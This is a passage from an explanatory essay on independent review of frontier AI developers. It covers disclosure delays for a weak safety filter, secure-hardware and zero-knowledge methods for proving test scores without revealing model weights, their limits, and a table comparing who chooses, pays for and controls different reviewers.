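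Finally, a developer may ask for time to fix a weakness before the reviewer publishes it. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days. A delay suits the invented developer's filter, because its failure rate is much less useful to an attacker once a better filter is in place, but customers keep relying on the weak filter in the meantime. Anthropic launched new models on September 1 and September 22, 2026, so a newer model could easily come out before a 90-day delay ends. The delay should end on a set date whether or not the company has fixed the problem, and the reviewer should be free to say immediately that a serious problem exists.

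Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system read material that is too sensitive to share, then summarise it for the auditor. No extra person would learn the secret. But the auditor would have to trust the summary, and the system that wrote it might come from the developer under review.

### Proving a result without showing the model

Technology could reduce the need for trust. There are two main ways to confirm that a test gave a particular result without letting the assessor see the model.

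The first uses secure hardware, which runs a program in a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read. A test could work like this:

1. The developer and the assessor agree on a program that will run the test and calculate the score, and both inspect its code.
2. The chip loads the program and produces a signed statement identifying it. The signature relies on a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
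3. Both sides check the statement. The developer then sends in its model in encrypted form, and the assessor sends in its test questions the same way.
4. The chip decrypts both inside the sealed area, runs the test and releases only the score, with another signature.
5. Anyone can check the signature to confirm that the agreed program produced the score.

Private evaluation protects the assessor's secrets as well as the developer's. A developer that can see the questions could train its model to pass the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who emphasised that, in a recent private evaluation, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

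MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark, based on a dataset called MEL-bio, whose secure computation took just over a minute. That excludes the time people need to write the test and agree on the program. It is also weak evidence of how long the computation would take for tests in which a model works on a task for hours with other software.

Secure hardware requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such chips. The second method, called a zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead:

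1. The developer publishes a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but a different model would produce a different string, so the developer can't quietly swap models later.
2. The developer runs the test on its own computers and generates a mathematical proof that the model matching the string gave these answers.
3. The assessor checks the proof without seeing the weights, usually in much less time than the developer took to generate it.

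The drawback is that generating the proof takes a long time. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their method could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving the answers to 100 dangerous requests would take 25 hours on the same equipment, and the leading models are probably far larger.

Either method would stop the hypothetical developer from claiming that its filter missed three requests when it missed 31. Neither would reveal whether the 100 requests were too easy, or whether the developer ran ten tests and proved only the best result. The developer might also release a different filter from the one it tested, unless the assessor could check the released version against the published string.

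Good tests are also hard to design. NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research as saying it is very difficult to make sure that a test's results are very informative beyond its specific settings. A proof confirms that the developer reported the score correctly, but an expert still has to decide what the score means.

A proof can't show whether a redaction is justified either, because that depends on facts outside the model, such as what competitors already know, whether an attacker could use the number and how badly customers need it. A proof about the share of internal use that is monitored could confirm that the developer's logs give a figure of 40%, but not that the logs include everything the staff did.

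These methods would be most useful for checking reviewers' work without showing confidential material to more people. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests, as in Gujarat, but do so on sealed hardware without having a copy of the model.

### The four arrangements compared

Judges most resemble Gujarat's reformed auditors, because American federal courts generally assign them cases at random and taxpayers pay their salaries. The table's third-party row covers both voluntary reviews and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

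| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who controls publication? | Who sees the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | Nobody, because the developer reviews itself | The developer | The developer, within the ban on misleading statements | The developer's own staff |
| Court | The court assigns the judge, who can appoint a special master | Taxpayers pay the judge, and the parties usually pay special masters and experts | The judge, for documents filed with the court | The judge and, for most secrets, the opponent's outside lawyers and vetted experts |
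| Regulator | The government | Mostly taxpayers | The regulator, within the law on confidentiality | Officials and any outside experts they appoint |
| Third party | The developer | The developer in Illinois; donors, in METR's case | The assessor writes the report, but the developer can usually redact it and sometimes veto it; in Illinois the developer publishes a summary | The assessor's team, often after the developer has approved each member |
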